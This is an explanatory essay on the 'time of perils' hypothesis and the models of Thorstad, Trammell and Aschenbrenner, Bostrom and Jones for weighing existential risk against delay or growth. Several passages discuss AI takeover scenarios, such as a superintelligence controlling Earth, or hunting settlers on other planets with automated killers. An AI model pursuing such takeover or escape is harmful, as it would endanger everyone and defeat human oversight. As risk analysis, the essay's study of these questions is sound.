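The phrase "time of perils" comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan. In the 1990s he imagined that intelligent life on many planets discovers science, quickly gains the power to destroy itself, and then either learns to limit that power or dies out. Parfit had argued in 1984 that a war that killed everyone would be far worse than one that killed 99% of people, because it would also prevent all later lives. In 2011 he wrote that people now live at the "hinge of history", and that if they act wisely over the next few centuries, humanity will survive its most dangerous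 period. Ord calls this period the Precipice and dates it from the first atomic test in 1945. He argues that such a high risk can last no more than a few centuries, because humanity will either reduce it or be destroyed.

If the risk stayed at Ord's estimate of one in six per century, humanity would have only a 16% chance of surviving ten centuries, so a period of such high risk is unlikely to last long. But "one way or another" includes extinction as well as safety, and the argument gives no reason to expect safety.

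The hypothesis is that the risk is high, will fall soon, and will then stay very low. Someone could accept that the risk is high but think it is permanent, expect it to fall tenfold over a thousand years, or expect a few safe decades followed by a new weapon.

### What an end date does to the total

Suppose the risk is 1% a year for fifty years and then drops to one in a million a year. The total risk reaches 39% after fifty years, and the next thousand years add less than a tenth of a percentage point.

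| Yearly risk | Total after 50 years | 1,000 years | 10,000 years | 1 million years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% for ever | 39% | over 99.99% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 1% for 200 years, then one in a million | 39% | 87% | 87% | 95% |
| 1% for 50 years, then one in a million | 39% | 40% | 40% | 78% |
| 1% for 25 years, then one in a million | 22% | 22% | 23% | 71% |
| 1% for 50 years, then 1 in 10,000 | 39% | 45% | 78% | almost 100% |

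The length of the dangerous period matters as much as the yearly risk. The total risk is between 39% and 40% whether the yearly risk is 2% for 25 years, 1% for 50 years or 0.5% for 100 years. Halving the length of the period therefore reduces the total about as much as halving the yearly risk.

The total also depends on how low the risk falls. In the last row, the yearly risk falls a hundredfold. That level is nearly safe over the next century, but the total risk over ten thousand years is still 78%.

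Nobody knows when the dangerous period will end. Suppose that each year brings a 1% chance of catastrophe and a 2% chance that the danger ends for good, so that without a catastrophe the period would last fifty years on average. The chance that the catastrophe comes first is then about 1/(1 + 2), or 33%.

### Why a constant high risk makes prevention less valuable

The hypothesis also changes how much it is worth to reduce the risk. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, works this out by extending a model from Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Suppose that every century has the same value, v, if humanity gets through it, and that every century carries the same extinction risk, r. The expected value of the whole future is

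v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

At a risk of 20% a century, the future is worth four centuries like this one. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Now suppose that a policy cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later risks alone. It raises the chance of getting through this century by f × r. Getting through is worth v for the century itself and v(1 − r)/r for everything afterwards, which together make v/r. The policy therefore gains

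f × r × v/r = f × v.

Halving the risk gains half a century's worth of value whether the risk is 20% or 2%, because the size of the risk cancels out. At 20% there is ten times as much risk to remove, but humanity has a tenth as much to look forward to if it survives.

If the policy instead cuts the risk by one percentage point, it gains 0.05v when the risk is 20% and 0.5v when the risk is 2%, so the same cut is worth less when the world is more dangerous. Many people think both that existential risk is very high and that reducing it is astronomically valuable, but these views are inconsistent under this model.

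In *High risk, low reward*, a later version of the paper, Thorstad tries several ways to defend the combination. A policy that cut the risk by 10% in every century for ever would still gain only five-ninths of a century's value at a starting risk of 20%. Assuming that later centuries are worth more helps more, but it helps optimists most. If value grows with the square of time, a 10% cut in this century's risk gains 4.5v when the risk is 20% and 49,950v when it is 0.2%.

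### What happens when the model includes an end

The rescue that works is the time of perils. Let the risk be r for N centuries and then fall to a lower level q. A future that starts out safe is worth V = v(1 − q)/q, and cutting this century's risk by a fraction f gains

f × v × [1 − (1 − r)^N] + f × r × (1 − r)^(N−1) × V.

The part before the plus sign is always less than f × v. The rest is the extra chance of reaching safety, multiplied by what safety is worth.

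Suppose the risk is 20% in this century and the next, and 0.01% a century after that. The safe future is worth 9,999v. A 1% relative cut lowers this century's risk from 20% to 19.8%, which makes survival 0.2 percentage points more likely. Humanity then has an 80% chance of getting through the next century, so its chance of reaching safety rises by 0.16 percentage points. That is worth about 16v. If the 20% risk lasted for ever, the same cut would be worth 0.01v, or 1,600 times less. (Thorstad's text pairs the matching figure for a 10% cut, 160v, with a later risk of 0.1%, but the formula gives it for 0.01%.)

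| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.16v | 0.09v | 0.04v | 0.01v | 0.01v |
| 0.1% | 1.6v | 0.8v | 0.3v | 0.04v | 0.01v |
| 0.01% | 16v | 8.2v | 2.7v | 0.3v | 0.01v |

If the dangerous period will end, higher risk during it strengthens the case for prevention. If the risk in the two dangerous centuries were 2% instead of 20%, the 1% cut would gain about 2v instead of 16v. The risk no longer cancels out, because the length of the safe future doesn't depend on how dangerous this century is.

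This holds only while the dangerous period is short. If the period lasts N centuries, the gain from a given percentage cut in risk is greatest when the risk per century is about 1/N. With two dangerous centuries, the gain keeps growing until the risk reaches 50% a century. With ten, it starts to shrink at about 10%, because humanity will probably not reach safety whatever anyone does now. Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20% chance of dying every day. The first faces it for a weekend, after which a long life is likely. That person has a 64% chance of surviving and good reason to spend money on protection. The second faces it for a year, has less than a one in 10^35 chance of surviving, and would do better to spend the money on enjoying the time left.

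The answer therefore depends heavily on whether the hypothesis is true. In 2022 Thorstad called it probably false, but in the later version of his paper he argues only that nobody has supported it well.

### Will people become wise or rich enough?

People who think the risk is high usually argue that technology has given humanity new ways to destroy itself. Thorstad points out that future technology will be even more powerful, so by the same reasoning the risk should rise, and anyone who expects it to fall has to explain why.

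Sagan and Ord hope that wisdom will end the dangerous period. Ord thinks humanity is still very young and can acquire virtues such as patience, prudence and unity. Thorstad replies that neither of them explains how this would happen or how much it would help. For example, a country with 5% of the world's people that cares only about its own citizens ignores 95% of the harm from extinction. If all countries united and acted as one, that country's reason to prevent extinction would become twenty times stronger, but the risk has to fall 2,000-fold to get from 20% to 0.01%. This comparison is rough, because a motive twenty times as strong might cut the risk by much more than a factor of twenty if the main problem is that every country is waiting for the others to act.

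Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an economic reason instead. As people get richer, a little more consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they will give up more for safety. Risk would then rise and later fall, a pattern that economists call a Kuznets curve. In their model,

hazard rate = constant × A^α × x^β,

where A is the level of technology and x is the fraction of possible consumption that people allow themselves. Actual consumption is A × x. Technology is dangerous in itself, but β is larger than α, so restraint can more than make up for it. For example, let α be 1 and β be 2. If technology becomes ten times as advanced and people only double their consumption, x falls to a fifth of its old value, and the hazard rate changes by a factor of 10 × (1/5)², or 0.4.

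Thorstad criticised Aschenbrenner's earlier version of the model for treating consumption, not technology, as the source of danger. The new model avoids that problem but still assumes a planner who chooses sensibly for everyone. Real governments would each suffer only part of the harm from extinction, so they tend to leave safety to others. A commenter in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of the early version, adds that countries may build dangerous weapons out of fear of their rivals, however rich they are. Safety technology can also be dangerous, since a system that deflects asteroids away from Earth could deflect them towards it.

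Growth without such a planner could increase the risk. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) considers a world run by AI that does nothing to reduce existential risks, where the hazard rate rises with the logarithm of consumption. If consumption grows exponentially, the hazard rate rises by the same small amount each year. Extinction is then eventually certain, and faster growth brings it sooner. Even if the hazard rate starts at zero and rises by only 0.0001 each year, the chance of extinction reaches 50% after about 118 years.

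### Would it help to live on several planets?

Sagan thought that every civilisation that survives must eventually settle other worlds. If ten worlds each had an independent 20% risk of extinction in a century, the chance of losing all ten in that century would be about one in ten million. But as with Eubanks's hard drives, extra worlds would not help against a disaster that reached them all.

Thorstad doubts that the main dangers would be independent across settlements. Settlements would protect people well against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts the existential risk from natural causes this century at only 1 in 10,000, against 1 in 6 for all existential risks. It is hard to imagine a few colonists on Mars stopping a superintelligent machine that controls all life on Earth. Settlements around distant stars might have years of warning, but they are many millennia away, too late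 for the dangerous period to be short.

Ord argued that a misaligned AI that struck one planet would almost certainly strike the rest. Matthew Rendall (2024) replies in *Space settlement and the time of perils* that a few surviving settlements would be enough for humanity to have a long future. Rendall argues that a hostile program sent between planets needs someone to receive it, and that some groups would leave Earth to get away from everyone else. These groups might refuse all contact, build their own AI to guard against intruders, or give up modern technology.

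Some readers of the post were not persuaded. One pointed out that an AI could send automated killers instead of a message, that spacecraft can already reach Pluto in about ten years, and that settlements on such hostile worlds would be easy to destroy. Rendall thought that an AI would need strange motives to hunt down hermits, but the first reader answered that an AI that wanted all available resources would have a motive to kill people on Pluto as well as on Earth. Another reader doubted that settlers could survive without advanced technology, which would rule out the simpler refuges.

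Rendall's argument gives more reason to think that humanity might survive in the very long run than that the danger will end soon. It makes permanent safety more plausible, but Earth would remain exposed for centuries first.

### Can AI end the danger it creates?

Carl Shulman, who writes about existential risk, expects it to approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives. EA Forum's *Time of perils* reproduces his reasons. Cheap detectors, barriers and sterilisation would stop biological threats. Advanced technology would let neutral countries live through a nuclear winter, and local production would help economies recover from disruption. Wealth would protect people from natural disasters, and space settlement would protect civilisation from local ones. Aligned AI would block misaligned AI, and AI police could enforce a ban on wars of mass destruction for billions of years.

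AI matters most on this list because Ord puts its risk this century at about one in ten, more than all the other dangers combined. If his total is one in six, the others carry about 7%. So getting safely through the arrival of superintelligence would not end the time of perils unless AI also reduced those other risks. In *Extinction risk and longtermism*, Rendall suggests that it might, if a benign superintelligence gained a permanent advantage over all competitors. Thorstad's papers set this possibility aside in a footnote, so their case against the time of perils hypothesis omits what many supporters consider the main reason to believe it.

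The danger from AI might not end with the takeoff period, though, and even a danger that fades quickly can add a lot to the total risk if it starts high. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, also considers a case in which a share of the final state hazard continues after takeoff and shrinks as safety research goes on. On Gan's figures, if a tenth of that hazard continued and then halved every eight months, the total risk at full speed would rise from 75% to about 88%.

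A more pessimistic view is that AI risk will persist because new people keep gaining access to dangerous systems and inventors keep finding new dangers. Suppose five groups can build a dangerous AI and each runs a risk of 0.01% a year, for a combined risk of 0.05%. If the number of groups doubles every five years, there will be more than 5,000 after fifty years, with a combined risk of 40% a year. To keep the combined risk steady, each group would have to halve its risk every five years.

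Shulman answers that aligned AI would stop the others. This might work, but someone would have to keep the protective AI trustworthy, and a government that could police everyone for billions of years could also oppress them for that long. Since permanent tyranny could itself be an existential catastrophe, the policing would have to be effective and benign to end the time of perils.

### Is this century so unusual?

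In *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill doubts more generally that this century is the most influential one humanity will live through. If a billion years lie ahead and every century is equally likely to be the most influential, the chance that it is this one is one in ten million, so it would take very strong evidence to show that it is.

MacAskill's argument is about how influential a century is, not how dangerous it is, and it is questionable to treat every century as equally likely to be the most influential or the most dangerous. People can invent nuclear weapons or superintelligence for the first time only once, and they are likely to do so early in a long history of technology. The starting odds are also so small only because the future is assumed to be very long, which is possible only if the risk falls. The argument is a good reason not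 to assume that the present is special, but specific evidence about technology should count for more than the number of centuries.

Humans have lived through about 3,000 centuries, which would have been practically impossible at a risk of 20% a century, so a risk that high would be new. But that record fits a permanent rise in risk just as well as a temporary one.

### Does a temporary danger excuse a high rate?

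If the danger will end, a government can meet a limit on total risk. With a limit of 10% and a danger that lasts fifty years, the yearly risk can be about 0.21%, leaving aside the small risk afterwards. If the danger lasts a hundred years at that rate, the total risk is 19%. A government that sets the yearly risk this way will therefore stay within its limit only if the danger ends by the date it expected.

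The total risk depends on whether the dangerous period ends at all. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 1% a year, with an even chance that it ends after fifty years or never ends. The total risk over five centuries is then about 69%, compared with 39% if it were certain to end after fifty years.

Developers could use the same hypothesis to defend a high rate as temporary. A risk of 1% a year sounds more tolerable for twenty years than for ever, though it adds up to 18% even over twenty years. If the end is then postponed by twenty years at a time until a century has passed, and developers repeat the defence each time, the total reaches 63%. Anyone who relies on an end date should have to say what will end the danger, and accept a lower yearly risk if the date is postponed.

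The excuse has a deeper problem under Thorstad's model, because the safer the future will be, the more people lose by not reaching it. In the earlier example, a 1% cut in this century's risk was worth 16 centuries if the danger would end and one-hundredth of a century if it wouldn't. If the danger will end, the total risk is smaller, but removing any part of it is worth far more. An eventual end to the danger could justify a high rate only if taking the risk were necessary to end the danger sooner or to gain some other very large benefit.

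### How to tell an ending danger from a lasting one

As with nuclear war, several years without a catastrophe would be only weak evidence that the danger had passed. Trends in the causes of risk would be better evidence. If AI danger is ending, assessors should find that each new model carries less risk than the last even though it can do more, and that the risk is shrinking fast enough for the yearly risks to add up to a finite total. Methods that made earlier models safe should mostly work on later ones. If researchers keep having to replace those methods, or keep discovering serious new kinds of failure at the same rate as before, the danger will probably last.

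The number of groups that can build dangerous systems also matters. If such systems became cheaper to build, the danger would probably last, unless defences improved at least as quickly or governments could reliably stop anyone who tried to build them.

If the economic argument is right, societies should give up a growing share of their potential consumption in exchange for safety as they get richer, which can be checked. Gan cites Anthropic's figure that about 6% of its research computing went to safety in one week of 2026. That is only one week at one company, but a series of such figures would show whether the share is rising. Environmental protection is a less encouraging precedent. Thorstad notes that richer societies tend to protect the environment more, but too slowly to prevent serious damage from climate change.

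Nobody can observe whether a superintelligence stays under control, or whether it suppresses other dangers, before someone has taken the most dangerous step and built one. Until then, developers who say the danger will end with superintelligence are relying on a forecast about untested systems.

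## When is one large risk better than many small ones?

Refusing to take a dangerous step doesn't bring the total risk to zero, because the background risk from all other sources continues every year that people wait. A large risk taken once can therefore leave humanity with a better chance of survival than a small one that never stops.

Suppose the background risk of extinction is 0.2% a year. Humanity could build a superintelligence that carries a 10% risk of extinction when someone first turns it on, but would then cut the background risk to 0.002% a year.

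| Period | Total risk without the step | Total risk with the step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 2.0% | 10.0% |
| 53 years | 10.1% | 10.1% |
| 100 years | 18% | 10.2% |
| 500 years | 63% | 10.9% |
| 1,000 years | 86% | 11.8% |

The step gives the better chance of survival only over periods longer than about 53 years. To find this break-even horizon, set the two chances of survival equal, so that 0.9 × 0.99998^T = 0.998^T. In general,

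T = −ln(1 − q) / (b − c),

where q is the risk of the step, b is the background hazard rate before it and c is the rate afterwards. If the step only halved the background risk, the horizon would double to about 105 years.

Whether the step raises or lowers a person's chance of dying in a catastrophe depends on how long they have left to live. Someone with 25 years left has a 4.9% chance if nobody takes the step and a 10% chance if somebody does. For a newborn who will live to 85, the figures are 16% and 10%.

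Over a long enough period, almost any one-off risk looks better than waiting. Over more than about 2,300 years, even a step with a 99% risk of extinction gives a better chance of survival. But this assumes that the background risk would stay at 0.2% a year throughout and that nobody could find a safer way to reduce it. It also treats the choice as now or never, although people could take the step later.

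### How long is it worth waiting?

Waiting gives researchers time to make the transition to superintelligence safer, but adds years of background risk. Bostrom and Gan both credit Binder (2021) with a simple model of this choice. In the model, the aim is to maximise the chance that humanity gets through the transition, after which the danger is over.

Let b be the background hazard rate and q the risk of the transition. Suppose that safety research reduces q at a proportional rate g, so that a risk of q₀ today becomes q₀e^(−gt) after t years. To survive, humanity has to get through t years of background risk and then through the transition. The chance of doing both is

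e^(−bt) × (1 − q).

Waiting a little longer reduces the first factor at a proportional rate b. It also raises the second factor, 1 − q, at a proportional rate gq/(1 − q). Waiting is worthwhile as long as the gain is larger than the loss, so the best time to take the step is when

gq/(1 − q) = b, which gives q = b/(g + b).

If the background risk is 0.1% a year, and the transition risk is 10% today and falls by 5% a year, humanity's chance of survival is highest if people wait about 33 years, until the transition risk is just under 2%. That chance is 94.9%, compared with 90% if they make the transition immediately. Waiting more than about 105 years would be worse than not waiting at all.

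The best wait depends heavily on both rates. These figures all start from a transition risk of 10%:

| Background risk per year | Safety progress 1% a year | 5% a year | 20% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 231 years | 78 years | 26 years |
| 0.1% | 10 years | 33 years | 15 years |
| 1% | no wait | no wait | 4 years |

Faster safety progress can make the best waiting time longer or shorter. At a background risk of 0.1%, progress of 1% a year is too slow to justify a long wait, while progress of 20% a year removes most of the risk so soon that a long wait is unnecessary.

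*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* concludes that delay tends to lower the total risk if the risk from AI is high relative to all other existential risks combined. That is a reasonable first guess, but the rate of safety progress matters too, because waiting doesn't help with a high risk that never falls. If the transition risk starts at 50% and falls by one percentage point a year, waiting the first year raises the chance of a safe transition from 50% to 51%. This is a relative gain of 2%, so the wait is worthwhile unless the background risk is above about 2% a year.

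### What if everyone alive is going to die anyway?

Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery to argue that waiting is also dangerous. A patient with severe heart disease has only a small chance of dying on any given day, but those chances add up, so an operation that might kill the patient at once could still be the best way to live longer. People alive today face a similar risk from ageing and illness. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks superintelligence could prevent most such deaths.

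The simplest version of his argument compares building superintelligence now with never building it. Bostrom assumes that the average person alive has 40 years left. With superintelligence, medicine might keep everyone's risk of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone immediately, building it raises life expectancy when

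(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

or when x is below 97%. If superintelligence would add only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

Bostrom then allows for waiting. The result has the same form as the earlier timing rule, but the yearly death rate takes the place of the background risk of extinction. The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

q = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r),

where m₀ is the death rate before superintelligence (1/40 a year), m₁ is the rate afterwards (1/1,400) and r is the rate of safety progress. If researchers reduce the risk by 5% a year, this comes to 32%. With a 10% risk today, people should therefore launch immediately, whereas the earlier rule told them to wait 33 years. The main reason for the difference is that 2.5% of people die each year in Bostrom's model, which is 25 times the earlier background risk of 0.1%.

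If the risk today were 50%, the best wait would be about nine years. If people discount the future at 3% a year, the best wait rises to about 15 years, because most of the extra centuries of life then count for little, while an early death still counts almost fully. If life after superintelligence would also be twice as good, the best wait falls to about six years. Bostrom also finds that people are somewhat more cautious if they value each extra year less the more years they already expect.

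In a more detailed version of the model, safety research speeds up once researchers have a system capable of AGI to study, and later slows as they run out of easy problems. The best plan is often to reach that point quickly and then pause for a few months or years before full deployment, which Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If safety tests are available, people should decide when to deploy after seeing the results instead of fixing a date in advance.

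The constant death rate overstates how many people would die during a short wait. At 2.5% a year, 200 million of the world's eight billion people would die annually. The actual figure is 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year (0.8%), because most people have decades left to live. With the actual death rate in the formula, the risk at which a short wait stops being worthwhile falls from 32% to about 12%. Medical progress without superintelligence would also weaken the case for haste. If it doubled remaining life expectancy to 80 years, Bostrom's 32% would fall to 18%.

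### Who has to agree to the operation?

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom counts only people alive today, although Bostrom's earlier work helped make the case for caring about the far future. Bostrom acknowledges that his paper leaves out future people and doesn't by itself support any policy. Häggström is not satisfied with this, and fears that policymakers and AI company leaders will use Bostrom's conclusion without its qualifications.

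The answer depends heavily on whether future people count. With a 10% risk today, 5% safety progress and a 0.1% background risk, a 33-year wait raises humanity's chance of survival by 4.9 percentage points. For the eight billion people alive now, that increase would save about 390 million lives on average. But at the current rate, about two billion people would die of ordinary causes during the wait. If superintelligence would save those two billion, waiting would lose more of the present population than it saves. If the survival of all later generations also counts, the wait could easily be worthwhile.

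Häggström's second objection is that patients can refuse surgery, but nobody could opt out of a superintelligence that might kill everyone. He accepts that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, and asks instead for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom does not discuss consent in his paper, but he does note that people who are old, ill or poor have more to gain from an early launch than others do, and less to lose. This weakens the surgery comparison, because an operation that is right for one patient would be forced on others who are better off waiting.

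Häggström also doubts that expected years of life are what people care about. He thinks most people would not accept even a 1% chance of being killed in 2030 in order to live to 1,000. That is a guess, and some people who are close to death might answer differently. But people do care about other things, such as whether their children survive and whether humanity has a future. Bostrom discusses concern for relatives and friends, and argues that it roughly cancels out because the young and the old care about each other. His argument doesn't cover concern for people who have not been born.

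Another problem with expected life-years is that a 10% chance that everyone dies reduces average life expectancy by as much as the certain death of 10% of people. Bostrom notes that the calculation works for either. Most people would be horrified by a plan that was certain to kill 800 million people so that the rest could live longer. Yet the 10% risk of extinction is worse in one respect, because if it happened, nobody would be left to carry on. A defender could reply that killing people deliberately is different from developing a technology that might go wrong, but the calculation leaves out that difference too.

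### How much extinction risk is economic growth worth?

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Jones (2023) asks how long people should use an AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries the same risk of extinction each year they use it. They can stop at any time and keep the wealth they have gained.

Another year of use is worthwhile if

yearly risk × value of a year of life ≤ growth rate,

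where the value of a year of life is measured in years of consumption. In the United States, Jones puts it at about six, since people value a year of life at around $250,000 and consume around $40,000. At a yearly risk of 1%, the cost of using the AI for another year is 1% × 6 = 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% gain. As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more to them, and they should stop when it is worth ten years of consumption. At a yearly risk of 2%, the cost is already 12%, so they should never start.

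How soon they should stop depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer, which economists measure with a number called γ. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing. If γ is 2, wellbeing has a ceiling, and by Jones's figures the average American has already reached six-sevenths of it.

| γ | Best length of use at 1% a year | Total risk accepted | Largest one-off risk worth taking | The same, if AI also halves the death rate |
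|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (1.01 for one-off risks) | 40 years | 33% | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 4% | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 2% | 1.9% | 27% |

The last two columns come from a second model, in which the whole risk comes at once when people adopt the AI. Jones's planner accepts a similar total risk whether it comes year by year or all at once, though the two models differ in other ways. The value of γ matters much more than the timing. If γ is 1, people should accept a one in three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer, but if γ is 2, they should stop after becoming 57% richer.

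The tolerable risk rises sharply if AI also prolongs life. Halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200, and that benefit isn't limited by any ceiling on the value of consumption. Bostrom finds even higher risks tolerable because he assumes a much longer life. But if γ is 2 and AI does not prolong life, even infinite wealth would justify a one-off risk of only about 7%. *The Economics of p(doom)* similarly finds that when γ is above 1, a planner should tolerate very little extinction risk, however fast AI makes the economy grow.

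Jones says the 1% and 2% risks are made up. When γ is 1, doubling the risk from 1% to 2% cuts the best length of time to use AI from 40 years to zero, and nobody can estimate the yearly risk of AI precisely enough to tell those two figures apart. The models also leave out the option of waiting for a safer AI, as Jones acknowledges. And they include no background risk of extinction, so in them a world that stops using AI has no risk of extinction at all.

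### Does faster progress lower the total?

Trammell and Aschenbrenner make the opposite assumption, that stagnation is dangerous. If the hazard rate depends only on how advanced technology is, faster progress means less time at each dangerous level, so it can't increase the total risk. It reduces the total risk if the hazard rate was already going to fall quickly enough for survival to be possible. Otherwise, a temporary speed-up can't prevent an eventual catastrophe, but a permanent one sometimes can, by making the hazard rate fall quickly enough.

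In their numerical example, the yearly risk is now about 0.1% and rising, and humanity has about a 65% chance of long-run survival. They imagine technology suddenly leaping ten years ahead. The yearly risk would jump to 0.12%, breaking a yearly limit of 0.11%. But humanity would skip the risk from those ten years, and its chance of long-run survival would rise by about 0.7 percentage points.

This result applies when all technology advances together. Speeding up AI alone could bring its dangers sooner without also speeding up the defences against them, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which that kind of acceleration makes catastrophe certain.

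The result also changes if the danger comes from making new advances, as a step hazard does, instead of from having the technology. Suppose the hazard rate is proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power ζ, which nobody has measured for AI. Doubling the speed then multiplies the hazard rate by 2^ζ but halves the time each advance takes, so the total hazard changes by a factor of 2^(ζ−1). If ζ is 1, speed makes no difference to the total. If ζ is 2, perhaps because hurried developers miss warning signs, doubling the speed doubles the total. If ζ is one half, doubling the speed cuts the total by 29%.

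Even if faster progress would lower the total risk, stopping before the most dangerous advances might lower it further. Stopping is safest if all the danger comes from new advances, but if existing technology is also dangerous, a permanent stop makes catastrophe certain eventually. In the newer version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner add that the safest growth rate may be high. Up to that rate, people don't have to choose between getting richer and being safer.

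In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, sensible policy strengthens the case for growth, because richer people give up more consumption for safety. They warn that bad enough policy could reverse their result, and that the result is not an argument against regulating dangerous technologies. The policy effect is likely to matter less over an 18-month AI takeoff, which leaves little time for people to get richer and for governments to respond. Gan finds that within such a period, when safety research takes computing power from customers, developers should do more of it early, because what they learn then protects every later model.

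The choice of horizon also matters. If the risk never falls towards zero, catastrophe is inevitable, and faster progress can bring it closer. A society that stayed at a safer, more primitive level of technology might last much longer on average, though it would also die out eventually.

### What does the comparison require?

Anyone who argues for taking a large risk now to avoid many small ones later needs to estimate how much of the background risk this would remove. Ord's figures put the risk from dangers other than AI at about 7% this century, or 0.07% a year. If superintelligence would end all those dangers, but building it today carries a 10% risk that safety progress cuts by 5% a year, the timing rule gives a wait of almost 40 years. If the background risk were 1% a year, the rule would give no wait.

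The background risk may also rise during the wait. Bostrom suggests that systems just short of AGI could, for example, help people make biological weapons, which is another reason to keep a late pause short.

The step must also have a good chance of lowering the risk afterwards. In the example at the start of this section, the break-even horizon was 53 years. If superintelligence has only an even chance of cutting the background risk, which otherwise stays at 0.2% a year, the horizon becomes about 101 years. If a similar 10% step came every fifty years, because each new generation of AI was as dangerous as the last, the steps alone would carry an average risk of about 0.21% a year. That is more than the background risk they were meant to remove, so taking them would leave humanity worse off over any horizon.

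Finally, the comparison depends on the period over which survival is judged, and estimates of risk cannot determine that period. Two people could agree on every probability in the original example and still disagree about whether to take the step. Someone who cares only about survival over the next forty years should refuse it, while someone who cares about the next two hundred should accept it unless waiting would make it safer.
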